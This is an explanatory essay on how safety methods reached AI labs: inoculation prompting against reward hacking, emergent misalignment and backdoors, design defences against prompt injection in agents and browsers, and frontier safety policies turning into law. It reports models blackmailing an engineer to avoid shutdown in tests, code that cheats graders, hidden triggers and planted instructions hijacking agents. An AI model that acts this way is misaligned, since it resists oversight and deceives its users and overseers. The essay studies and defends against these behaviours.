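Training on human feedback about conversations may also not carry over to other kinds of work. Anthropic found that models from across the industry sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The safety training for Claude 4, Anthropic's leading model family at the time, had used mostly human feedback on chats and included no examples of a model using tools on its own.

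### Asking for the behaviour a lab doesn't want

Fixing the grader is the obvious remedy for reward hacking, but a lab may have thousands of training tasks and can't find every loophole. Inoculation prompting keeps the flawed task and changes the instruction. Two groups published papers on it within days of each other in October 2025.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. The model must write a function that finds a number's smallest prime divisor, and a test checks that the answer for 10 is 2. The example solution in the training data always returns 2, so it passes the test but gives the wrong answer for 15. A model trained on many solutions like this learns to cheat. When asked for a function that returns the first element of each list in a collection, it writes one that always returns the answer the test expects.

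To inoculate the model, the researchers add to each training prompt a sentence asking for code that works only on the given test. They leave the cheating solutions unchanged. After training, they give the model an ordinary request without the added sentence, and it now tends to write a function that works on any collection of lists.

The likely reason is that training changes a model most when the model gave the example a low probability. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of cheating on an ordinary request and an 80% chance when told to cheat. For a simple choice between cheating and not cheating, each example of cheating pushes the model towards cheating in proportion to one minus that probability, which is 0.99 without the instruction and 0.20 with it. Some of the remaining push teaches the model to cheat when instructed to, which matters less if users never give that instruction.

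Wichers and colleagues tested the method on small, openly available models in four settings. They compared it with leaving training unchanged and adding a warning against the bad behaviour only when the model was in use.

| Task | Unwanted lesson in the training data | Instruction added in training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python exercises | Write code that only passes the visible test | Make the code work only on that test | Less cheating and more correct solutions than with the warning |
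| Rating restaurant reviews | Reviews that mention ambience deserve high ratings | Rate those reviews higher | The best instruction recovered most of the lost accuracy |
| Greatest common divisors | The user's answer is always right | Behave as if the user is right | Most instructions reduced false agreement, usually with a small loss of accuracy |
| Replies to Reddit posts | Persuasive replies are rude | Write a mean reply | Four of five instructions reduced harassment more than the warning |

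With two of the four instructions tested, one model solved more coding problems after training than before, even though every solution in its training data was a cheat. It presumably learned to write valid Python from those solutions without learning to cheat. Unrelated instructions, such as following a style guide, worked much worse, so the benefit did not come merely from changing the prompt.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) began *Inoculation Prompting* with a less practical example. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. When they told the model in the training prompts that it always spoke Spanish, it later answered new questions in English, often still in capitals. When they told it to use capitals instead, it later answered in Spanish with normal capitalisation.

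Tan and colleagues then applied the method to emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated ways. A model trained to write insecure code, for instance, may start praising Nazis. During training, they told the model that it was a malicious, evil assistant. This greatly reduced the wider misbehaviour with three sets of training data, one of which contained only strange tastes in art and music. The model still learned the narrow behaviour, so inoculation would not by itself make its code secure.

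The method also helped against backdoors, which are hidden phrases that switch on bad behaviour. The researchers trained a model on 6,000 pieces of insecure code whose prompts contained a secret trigger and 6,000 pieces of secure code whose prompts did not. Instructing the model that it was evil whenever it saw an unusual token (a piece of text) largely disabled the trigger. The defender had to suspect that a trigger existed but did not need to know what it was.

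### Where inoculation falls short

Both groups reported limits in their original papers. The developer has to know which behaviour to ask for. Small changes in wording can also matter a great deal. On the maths task, telling a model to "behave" as if the user was right worked much better than telling it to "respond" that way. As a rule of thumb, Wichers and colleagues suggest choosing the instruction that most strongly produces the bad behaviour before training. The correlation between an instruction's strength on this test and its success as inoculation ranged from 0.57 to 0.90 in the four cases where they could measure it. This makes the rule useful but far from reliable. In two of the six models tested, inoculation also made the model more willing to misbehave when asked. Longer training sometimes weakened the protection.

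In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) later reported a more worrying problem. They confirmed that inoculated models did well on standard tests, but the misbehaviour returned when a prompt resembled the training instruction, even if the prompt was harmless or had the opposite meaning. A lab could therefore run its usual tests, find nothing wrong and release a model that misbehaves when a customer happens to use similar wording.

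A more conventional remedy showed the same weakness as inoculation. Dubiński and colleagues also trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. Those models could pass the standard tests too, but still misbehaved when the prompt contained cues related to code.

The results were better, though still imperfect, when the training examples came from the model itself or included written reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues tested these conditions because they are closer to how Anthropic probably uses the method. The researchers didn't reproduce large-scale reinforcement learning, so the size of the problem in a commercial model remains uncertain.

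Other researchers have tried to work out which prompts bring the behaviour back. According to *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), prompts do this more strongly when they produce internal activity closer to that produced by the training instruction. Similarity in internal activity predicted the effect better than similarity in wording, which might help a lab choose which prompts to test. Inoculating at an earlier stage of training did not remove the problem. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented word to mark bad behaviour at that stage, and found that prompts containing the word still increased misbehaviour, often even when the prompt negated the instruction.

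### Anthropic's use of inoculation

Anthropic stated in its November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 that it had used inoculation prompting on a significant subset of its coding tasks since training Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, including those most open to reward hacking. It described one instruction, which encouraged the model to maximise its performance on objective grading criteria. This is evidence of routine use in commercial training, although it comes from the company itself. Anthropic appears to be the only large lab to have documented such use.

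The dates make it hard to credit outsiders with the practice. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 in May 2025, about five months before the two papers appeared, so the papers can't have been the source of the practice's first use. A reader could easily assume they were, because the system card cites both.

The idea might still have come from outside. In February 2025, Betley and colleagues, including Tan, reported that training a model on insecure code did not cause broad misalignment when the users in the training data asked for the code for a class. Tan and colleagues later explained this result as a kind of inoculation. Anthropic's staff could have read the February paper while training Claude 4, or thought of the method independently. No public evidence shows which happened.

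The groups that published inoculation prompting were not equally independent of Anthropic. Wichers and Ebtekar were Anthropic fellows. Their co-authors included two Anthropic employees, five participants in the MATS mentoring programme, and one researcher each from Redwood Research and Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley. Anthropic's mentors pitch projects to fellows, so this one may have begun with work the company was already doing. Tan's group had looser ties to Anthropic. Its members came from the nonprofit Center on Long-Term Risk, University College London, McGill University and the UK AI Security Institute, and three charitable funders gave grants for the work.

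The groups were in contact before publication. Wichers and colleagues learned that Tan's group was testing the same idea and adopted the name Tan suggested for it. Samuel Marks, one of the Anthropic employees on the fellows' paper, also gave Tan's group feedback. By October, people inside and outside the company were already exchanging ideas.

Published research also lagged behind Anthropic's practice. In their October post on Anthropic's research blog, Wichers and colleagues listed testing inoculation prompting in online reinforcement learning as future work. The next month, Anthropic disclosed in a system card that it had been using inoculation in reinforcement learning for months.

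The system card does not show how much inoculation helped. The rate of cheating fell from 14% for Claude Opus 4.1 to zero for Opus 4.5 on coding tasks that had often led earlier models to cheat, and from 80% to 55% on tasks designed to be impossible. But Anthropic had begun using inoculation before it trained either model, so other changes probably explain much of the improvement. The method is also meant to stop cheating from leading to worse behaviour elsewhere, which these figures don't measure.

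By late 2026, inoculation prompting was one of several defences. In *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) still described reward hacking as a problem without a general solution, and recommended inoculation alongside checking training tasks for loopholes and monitoring models' behaviour during training. Newer models may be improving. In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) reported findings that OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest models were far less likely to cheat on complex tasks, but these findings can't show which defence was responsible.

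Outsiders are also working on possible replacements. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes one, developed through MATS with a co-author from Anthropic. When a monitor catches the model cheating, the method confines what the model learns from that attempt to a separate set of parameters, which the developer deletes after training. In small models, this prevented even some cheating that the monitor had missed. The method takes more engineering work than adding a sentence to a prompt, so it will be a harder test of how readily labs adopt outsiders' work.

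### Why both methods fitted

Labs could use both methods with the kind of model they already had, whereas some more ambitious safety proposals would require them to replace it. RLHF added a stage after pretraining, which for GPT-3 took about 1.8% as much computing as pretraining. Inoculation needs only a few extra words in the training prompts. A lab can try either method on a small model, compare the results with ordinary training, and drop it if it works poorly. Rogers expected innovations with these features to spread quickly.

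Despite this fit, RLHF took five years to get from the backflip experiment to ChatGPT, partly because the language models of 2017 were too weak for anyone to want as assistants. Hiring Christiano mattered because RLHF needed a lab willing to fund research on it before it was useful. Inoculation prompting, by contrast, addressed a problem that labs already had, in training runs they were already doing.

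The two methods also offered companies different advantages. RLHF made a better product, so OpenAI would have had reason to use it even if it cared nothing about safety. Inoculation has less obvious appeal to customers, but it lets a lab keep using imperfect training tasks that would be expensive to repair. Relying on inoculation instead of fixing the graders could become a safety problem, because the model may still behave badly under some prompts.

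## Defences against instructions hidden in data

Labs could add RLHF and inoculation prompting to their existing training, but prompt injection is harder to deal with that way. In this attack, someone plants instructions in a web page, email or other material that a model will read, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. Training makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. In 2023 Simon Willison, an independent software developer, proposed limiting the damage by changing the system around the model. Google DeepMind published an improved version in 2025, but the browser agents that Google and OpenAI later released leave out its central protection.

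### Why models obey the wrong text

A language model receives its user's request and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and it has no reliable way to tell the user's instructions from the content. If the model can only write summaries, the worst result may be a bad summary. Agents can do much more damage because they send messages, spend money and change files on a user's behalf.

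Riley Goodside, who was known for experimenting with prompts, demonstrated the problem publicly on 11 September 2022. He asked GPT-3 to translate a sentence containing an instruction to ignore the request, and GPT-3 followed that instruction. Preamble, an AI security company, later said that it had privately reported the same weakness to OpenAI in May 2022. Willison (2022) named the problem "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, a blog post published the day after Goodside's demonstration. Willison had co-created Django, a popular tool for building websites, so many programmers already knew his work.

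Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, in which someone types database commands into a website's form and a carelessly written program runs them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the commands and the data to the database separately. Four days after naming prompt injection, he wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that he knew of no reliable fix for it.

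The name "prompt injection" also caused confusion, because many people took it to mean jailbreaking, in which the attacker is the user. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Willison complained that developers who make this mistake often ignore prompt injection because they assume the worst outcome is a chatbot embarrassing the company that made it.

The obvious defence is to train a model, or a separate filter, to recognise planted instructions. This helps, but an attacker can keep trying. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports the score OpenAI gave its model for robustness to instructions hidden in outside content. If this means that each attempt has a 2.87% chance of working, and if attempts were independent, an attacker would have about an even chance of success after 24 tries. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that resists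 one email will often resist a similar one, but attackers can also learn from their failures. Willison therefore considers even 99% a failing grade for security.

### The dual LLM proposal

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (April 2023), Willison proposed a design for assistants that developers could responsibly build even if nobody ever solved the problem inside the model. It uses two large language models (LLMs). A privileged model takes requests from the user and can use tools, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary software, which Willison called the controller, passes material between them.

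Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email.

1. The controller gives the request to the privileged model, which asks for the latest email.
2. The controller fetches the email and stores it under a label, such as VAR1. It tells the privileged model only the label.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of VAR1.
4. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model and stores the resulting summary as VAR2.
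5. The privileged model asks the controller to show VAR2 to the user, and the controller does so.

The privileged model never receives the email or the summary. Instructions planted in the email may take over the quarantined model and produce a misleading summary, but that model can't send or delete anything. Willison allowed one exception to this separation, for cases where the quarantined model only has to pick from a fixed list, such as "urgent" or "not urgent". The controller can then check that the answer is on the list and safely pass it to the privileged model.

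Willison called his solution "pretty bad". It would make assistants more complicated to build and less pleasant to use, and a single bug that passed untrusted text to the privileged model would undo the protection. A misleading summary could also lead a user to copy private data somewhere unsafe.

The separation also rules out some useful requests. An assistant built this way can copy a colleague's email into a to-do list, because that only requires moving text by its label, but it can't simply do whatever the colleague asks for in it, because the model that plans the actions can't read the email.

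Asking the user to approve each risky action would be easier to build, but Willison expected it to work badly. People want an assistant in order to avoid tedious work, and those who have to approve everything soon learn to click "OK" without reading.

### What CaMeL added

Google DeepMind's 2025 paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* turned Willison's pattern into a system called CaMeL. Willison (2025) reports in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that the paper credited him by name and called his pattern a significant step forward. It also identified a flaw he had not known about. This suggests the researchers got the idea from his blog rather than by working with him.

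In the paper's example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document he requested at a meeting, using the address in the meeting notes. The privileged model makes a sensible plan without reading the notes. But the quarantined model has to read them to find the address, and planted text could make it return a different one. The assistant would then send the document to a stranger, even though it followed the plan.

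CaMeL prevents this by tracking where each piece of data came from. The privileged model writes its plan as a short program in a restricted version of the programming language Python. A custom interpreter runs the program and tags every value with its source and who may read it. Because the address came from the notes, the interpreter treats it as untrusted, without any model having to judge whether it looks suspicious. If a security policy allowed emails only to trusted addresses, the system would block the message or ask the user to approve it.

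The researchers tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of agent tasks such as managing email and booking travel, some of which include planted instructions. In the revised version of their paper, CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees, compared with 84% for a system with no defence. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the approach to groups of agents, describes CaMeL as much more secure on AgentDojo than several simpler defences, with a fairly modest loss of usefulness. Those defences include spotlighting, which marks untrusted text so that the model can recognise it, and limiting an agent to the tools its task needs.

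The loss of seven percentage points would probably be larger for people who mostly want an agent to react to what it reads, because CaMeL's planner, like Willison's, has trouble whenever the right next step depends on the content of an email or web page.

CaMeL also requires someone to write and maintain its security policies. If the policies are too strict, users get so many approval requests that they stop reading them. The CaMeL paper concluded that prompt injection was not solved. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), which examines how businesses might use the system, argues that some features of Python make it hard to prove in advance where information will flow, and that a simpler, purpose-built language would give stronger guarantees.

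### Design patterns and rules of thumb

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argued that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models. They proposed agents that could still do useful work under tighter limits, which would prevent any untrusted text an agent had read from triggering harmful actions. The group included people from Google, IBM and Swisscom, as well as Edoardo Debenedetti of the Swiss university ETH Zurich, lead author of the CaMeL paper.

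They described six designs, including Willison's, and applied them to ten kinds of product.

| Design | How it limits the agent | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The agent picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | A customer service bot sends a link to the password page |
| Plan then execute | The agent settles its list of actions before reading untrusted text | An assistant reads today's calendar and emails it to a named person |
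| Map-reduce | A separate model with no tools reads each document and gives a restricted answer | Each model reports only whether one file is an invoice |
| Dual LLM | The planner handles untrusted text only by its label | An assistant summarises an email |
| Code then execute | The planner writes a complete program before anything reads untrusted text | CaMeL sends a document to an approved address |
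| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's wording before writing its reply | A sales bot quotes a price from a database, whatever discount the customer told it to give |

These designs limit the harm from planted text but don't always eliminate it. In the calendar example, text hidden in an appointment could change the email's content but not its recipient. In the invoice example, a malicious file could at worst be wrongly counted as an invoice.

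Such designs only work if a developer builds them into a product, so they don't help people who connect tools to an agent themselves. In June 2025, Willison offered those users a simpler rule, which was to avoid giving an agent all three parts of what he called the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. An agent with all three can leak its user's secrets, and removing any one blocks the leak.

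The phrase "lethal trifecta" spread quickly. That September, Willison (2025) noted that The Economist had used it twice within about a week. In *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup* (2025), he described coining and promoting technical terms as a hobby. A memorable name makes an idea easier for people inside a company to discuss and for outsiders to trace later.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) credits the lethal trifecta, along with a similarly named security policy for Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Under Meta's rule, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of three properties in one session:

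- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

The last property is broader than Willison's version, so the rule covers an agent that deletes files as well as one that leaks them. For example, a travel assistant that reads the web and knows its user's private details should ask before making a booking, and should not visit web addresses it has made up. An agent that needs all three properties also needs human supervision or another reliable check.

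Meta acknowledged that a user might approve a harmful action without thinking. It also expected the rule to fit some popular uses badly, such as agents that work in the background with nobody there to approve their actions. Meta published the rule as advice to developers, which doesn't establish that its own products follow it.

Google DeepMind and Meta both credited Willison, which is unusually clear evidence that he influenced them. Unlike Christiano or Anthropic's fellows, he reached them simply by publishing.

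### What Google and OpenAI released

In December 2025, Google's Chrome team credited the dual LLM pattern and CaMeL with partly inspiring the User Alignment Critic in the browser's new agent (Parker, 2025, *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*). The critic is a separate model that approves or rejects each action the agent proposes. It sees a description of the action but not the raw content of the web page, so planted instructions can't reach it directly. If it rejects an action, the agent can revise its plan, and after repeated failures the agent can hand control back to the user.

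Google's arrangement roughly reverses Willison's. He kept the planner away from untrusted text, whereas Chrome's planner reads web pages and Google isolates the critic, the model that checks the planner's decisions. Parker acknowledges that reading untrusted pages makes the planner "inherently vulnerable". The critic should catch an action plainly unrelated to the user's request, but it is less certain to catch a harmful action that looks like part of the task, because it must judge from limited information. CaMeL's policies instead apply fixed rules about where data came from.

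Chrome's agent has some fixed limits. Software restricts web addresses written by the model to known public ones, which makes it harder to hide private data in them. The agent must also ask the user before visiting some sensitive sites, such as banks. Google planned to keep two lists for each task, one of sites the agent could read and another of sites where it could also click and type. The first release included only the second list, because Google wanted to see how the limits affected people's tasks before adding more. Google also trains the model to resist known attacks, scans pages for planted instructions and offers bug bounties of up to $20,000 for serious breaches.

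OpenAI relied more on training to protect the agent in its Atlas browser. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that learns by trial and error to mislead the agent. OpenAI then trains the agent to resist the attacks that worked and improves the surrounding safeguards. The agent also asks for confirmation before some actions, such as buying something or sending an email. OpenAI compares the problem to online scams and doesn't expect anyone to solve it completely.

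By March 2026 OpenAI was putting more emphasis on limiting the damage from attacks that succeed. *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer service worker whose employer caps refunds because the worker will sometimes believe a dishonest customer. OpenAI wrote that filters often miss the most sophisticated attacks because spotting them is as hard as spotting a lie. It had added a safeguard called Safe Url, which checks whether the agent is about to send information from a conversation to another party. If so, the system either blocks the transfer or shows the user the information and asks for approval. OpenAI says its protection for links addresses only one kind of leak and doesn't make the content of a web page trustworthy.

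OpenAI also sells agents called Dots, which work continuously across the apps a user connects. According to *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), each Dot has its own computer, follows rules the user can customise and goes through a separate check before it acts. For persistent agents its own staff use, OpenAI combines automatic review with sandboxing, which confines a program to a restricted area of a computer.

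Anthropic used a similar mix of protections when it introduced a Chrome extension for Claude in August 2025. The company let users control which sites Claude could visit and asked them to confirm risky actions. New safeguards cut the share of successful attacks from 23.6% to 11.2% in the company's own tests, and later models have done better.

Training, filters and user confirmation can all still be broken, and the labs know this. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, researchers including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind got past most of the published defences they tested by adapting their attacks to each one. Willison (2025) discussed the paper alongside Meta's rule in *New prompt injection papers*.

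### Why the stronger design stayed out of browsers

Chrome's team cited CaMeL about eight months after Willison wrote about it, so the team knew about the design but still let Chrome's planner read web pages. The companies may have avoided the full design because it was expensive to build, because it made agents less useful, or because they would not have to pay for most of the harm from an attack.

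A company adopting CaMeL would have to write policies for every tool and run each plan through a special interpreter. But *Operationalizing CaMeL* notes that the system treats the language model as a black box, so a lab could use a model it already has. Google built the critic and the limits on sites, and OpenAI trained an automated attacker, so both could probably have built something like CaMeL if it had suited their products.

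Lost usefulness is a better explanation. CaMeL works best when an agent has a known set of tools, such as one that reads a calendar and another that sends an email. A browser agent has to handle pages it has never seen, and often can't choose its next click without reading the page. A planner that couldn't read the page would struggle with many of the tasks people buy the agent for. OpenAI says that Atlas's ability to work on almost any site makes it useful but also exposes it to attack.

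OpenAI's Lockdown Mode involves the same trade-off. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional setting that uses fixed rules to prevent data leaks by switching off or limiting features that connect ChatGPT to the web or other services. Web browsing uses only saved copies of pages, and Agent Mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks for the user, is also affected. OpenAI said that most users didn't need the setting. It could evidently build stricter protection but did not want to make everyone give up these features.

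The evidence about liability is more circumstantial. If an agent leaks a customer's private data, the customer may bear most of the harm. OpenAI puts "Elevated Risk" labels on some features and leaves users to decide whether to turn them on. It offered Lockdown Mode to large organisations in February 2026 and began extending it to personal accounts in June. Large organisations have more to lose from a leak and more power to demand protection, so if customers' bargaining power mattered, one would expect them to get it first. But companies often release specialised security features to business customers first.

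Willison found that vendors usually fixed reported leaks promptly, mostly by closing the route through which data could escape. Weak liability may help explain why companies released agents before they could fully secure them. It explains less well why they chose a critic or more training over CaMeL, because CaMeL's planner can't read web pages and stricter liability would not make it better at browsing.

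The labs may also believe that several imperfect layers will be good enough. OpenAI expects a sufficiently intelligent model to resist deception better than a human would, though it accepts that using such a model won't always be practical or affordable. If models improve fast enough, giving up useful features for a stronger guarantee could prove unnecessary. Until then, users bear some of the risk that this judgement is wrong.

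Rogers's idea of compatibility fits the case well if it covers the product as well as the model. Willison's proposal needed no new kind of AI, but it conflicted with the freedom that makes a browser agent appealing. Google adopted an isolated model that checks actions, which it could add without taking away that freedom, but left out the isolated planner.

Agents with narrower jobs would better test this explanation. A tool that sorts invoices or answers routine customer questions would lose little usefulness if its planner never read untrusted text. If companies leave out the separation in these tools too, lost usefulness can't be the main reason, and engineering cost or weak liability becomes more likely.

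## How safety policies spread from a nonprofit to most large labs

A frontier safety policy commits a lab in advance to stronger safeguards, or even a halt, if its models become dangerous. It covers the company's own decisions, whereas Willison's proposal was about how to build a product. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed such policies in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had published one, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have written versions of the idea into their rules.

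### METR's proposal

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* uses "scaling" to mean making AI systems more capable. A responsible scaling policy states which abilities a developer can handle safely with its current protections. It also states when it would be too dangerous to keep releasing or developing more capable models until those protections improve. METR wanted each policy to cover five things:

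- Limits, meaning the test results that would show it was unsafe to continue.
- Protections, meaning the safeguards needed to prevent a catastrophe.
- Evaluation, meaning tests that catch early signs of a dangerous ability.
- Response, meaning what the company will do if a model passes a limit before the protections are ready, including whether it will pause.
- Accountability, meaning how other people can check that the company is following its policy, and how the company may change it.

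One of METR's examples was biological weapons. If a lab's tests show that a new model could guide someone with little training through making one, the lab needs two safeguards. The first is to make sure that nobody, including its own staff, can get the model to help with a weapon. That might involve monitoring, restrictions on use and training the model to refuse. The second is enough security to stop anyone from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief could run a copy without the restrictions.

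A lab that can prevent both misuse and theft can release the model, and METR noted that the same abilities would probably help medical research. If the lab can't prevent misuse, it must not release the model or let its staff use it. If it can't prevent theft, it should secure the weights as well as it can and avoid developing more models with this ability until its security is good enough.

Anthropic's policy later defined a similar capability threshold more precisely. A model crosses this threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. Crossing it triggers the ASL-3 safeguards, which Anthropic first activated in May 2025.

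METR thought some abilities, such as automating AI research, might need protections so far beyond existing ones that a policy should call for an indefinite pause. But it suggested letting a company continue if it believed other developers were creating unacceptable risks and it had exhausted other ways to stop them. The company would then have to tell its employees, its board and governments that its own work was no longer safe.

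### Who designed and promoted the idea

In 2023, METR was called ARC Evals and was part of Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center. METR credited Christiano with much of the proposal's content and design and thanked Holden Karnofsky and Chris Painter for help with framing and language.

They were outsiders with unusually close ties to the labs. Christiano had worked at OpenAI with Dario Amodei, who was by then Anthropic's chief executive. In September 2023 Anthropic named Christiano as one of the first trustees of a body that would choose some of its directors. Beth Barnes, who led ARC Evals, had also worked at OpenAI. Painter became METR's policy director. Karnofsky had co-founded Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, and had sat on OpenAI's board. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company full-time in January 2025. Barnes's team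 had already tested GPT-4 and Claude before their release, so OpenAI and Anthropic had reason to take its advice seriously.

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023, a week before METR published its proposal, but the order of publication doesn't show who influenced whom. METR wrote that it had been consulting several parties about such policies, and Anthropic's first policy credited ARC Evals with originating the framework that inspired it. The two organisations had evidently exchanged ideas privately before either published, with METR providing the general design and Anthropic turning it into rules for its own models.

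In February 2026 Karnofsky described three original goals for the policies. The first was to make companies work urgently on safeguards, since falling short of their own public standards would be embarrassing. The second was to try out practices that governments might later require. The third was to build agreement about which AI abilities were dangerous and what to do about them. He said getting companies to pause voluntarily for long had never been a major aim.

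METR's 2023 text supports most of this account. It describes the policies as practice for later rules and as a way to decide which protections matter most. But METR gave pausing a larger role than Karnofsky does, because it expected accurate tests to halt development when they found dangerous abilities. Karnofsky was also defending a revision of Anthropic's policy he had led that loosened the company's commitment to pause. His account is good evidence of how he saw the project, but METR's other contributors may have hoped for more.

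### From one company to twelve

METR hoped more than one developer would have a reasonably strong policy within a few months. Anthropic (2026) claims its policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar ones "within a few months". OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's policy. But Google DeepMind took eight months, publishing its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, four days before an international AI summit in Seoul.

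At that summit, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to define thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless reduced, to explain how they would stay below those thresholds, and, in the extreme case, not to develop or release a model at all. They also agreed to publish their frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies joined later.

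METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered three policies. The March 2025 edition of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed twelve, adding those of Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. At least six of those nine companies published their policies in the first ten days of February. Amazon and xAI did so on the day the Paris summit opened.

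METR still listed twelve companies in December 2025. Of the other eight that had signed, IBM had only summarised its existing practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six that had published nothing: the three Chinese signatories (01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai), Inflection, Mistral and the Technology Innovation Institute.

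At the last full count, twelve companies had safety policies. That total has been a weaker measure of voluntary adoption since January 2026, when California began requiring the largest developers to have a policy. Companies also keep revising their policies. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's, five of them in the 3.0 series that began in February 2026.

Publishing a policy doesn't show that a company follows it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) examined five of the companies that had published one. Based on the companies' own reports, it listed two as having implemented most of their policies and a third as still implementing its policy. It could not determine how far the other two had got.

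Most of the policies focus on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and models that act on their own, and many use similar tests, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Companies differ in where they set thresholds, how often they test and what they promise to do about a dangerous model. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found many of the commitments too vague to predict what a company would do.

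### From voluntary policy to law

Some politicians were discussing responsible scaling before any company had much experience with it. METR's proposal cited a press release from a California state senator and a speech by Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary. Two years later, the idea began to appear in official rules.

| Rule | Who it covers | Main requirements | When it applies |
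|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Companies that sign it | A safety framework with measurable levels of risk | Published July 2025; the legal duties behind it began that August |
| California's SB 53 | Mainly developers of the largest models with revenue over $500 million | Publish and follow a framework; report serious incidents, usually within 15 days | From 1 January 2026 |
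| New York's RAISE Act | Mainly developers above the same revenue limit | Publish and follow a framework; register with the state; report serious incidents within 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |

The European code is voluntary, but it is based on the AI Act, which is binding. Companies that sign the code must define risk levels based on what a model can do, including at least one level the model has not yet reached. This closely resembles METR's idea of setting limits in advance.

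The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) openly builds on companies' safety policies. The legislature found that major developers had already made publishing such frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported enough to protect the public. The law therefore requires large developers to explain how they set capability thresholds, apply safeguards, protect model weights, use outside assessors and make sure staff follow the framework.

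SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. It concerns catastrophic risks, which it defines as foreseeable risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. But the legislature let each company set its own thresholds for action.

California law requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes and bars it from making materially false or misleading statements about doing so. Breaking a published commitment is therefore illegal as well as embarrassing. But the company can still rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes any major change and the reason for it within 30 days. The law therefore discourages companies from secretly ignoring a promise more than from openly weakening one. Penalties are capped at $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of annual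 revenue for any company the law classes as large.

New York started with a stricter bill. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from releasing models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, a week after President Trump issued an executive order meant to override state AI laws. But she objected that the bill imposed broad duties without enough detail. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she and the legislature agreed on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

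Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendments adopted California's revenue limit and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York opened its registration portal in November 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that the attorney general announced an enforcement unit a week later.

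Anthropic also took the idea to legislators directly. While states were debating these bills, it published its own proposal for transparency rules and presented it as a recommendation for lawmakers, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. So even where METR's idea reached a legislature, a lab may have brought it there and chosen which parts to emphasise.

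METR now helps companies follow the rules that grew out of its proposal. It offers to advise labs on their policies, and its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template they can copy freely. The template draws mainly on the European code.

### Do legislators mostly require what companies already do?

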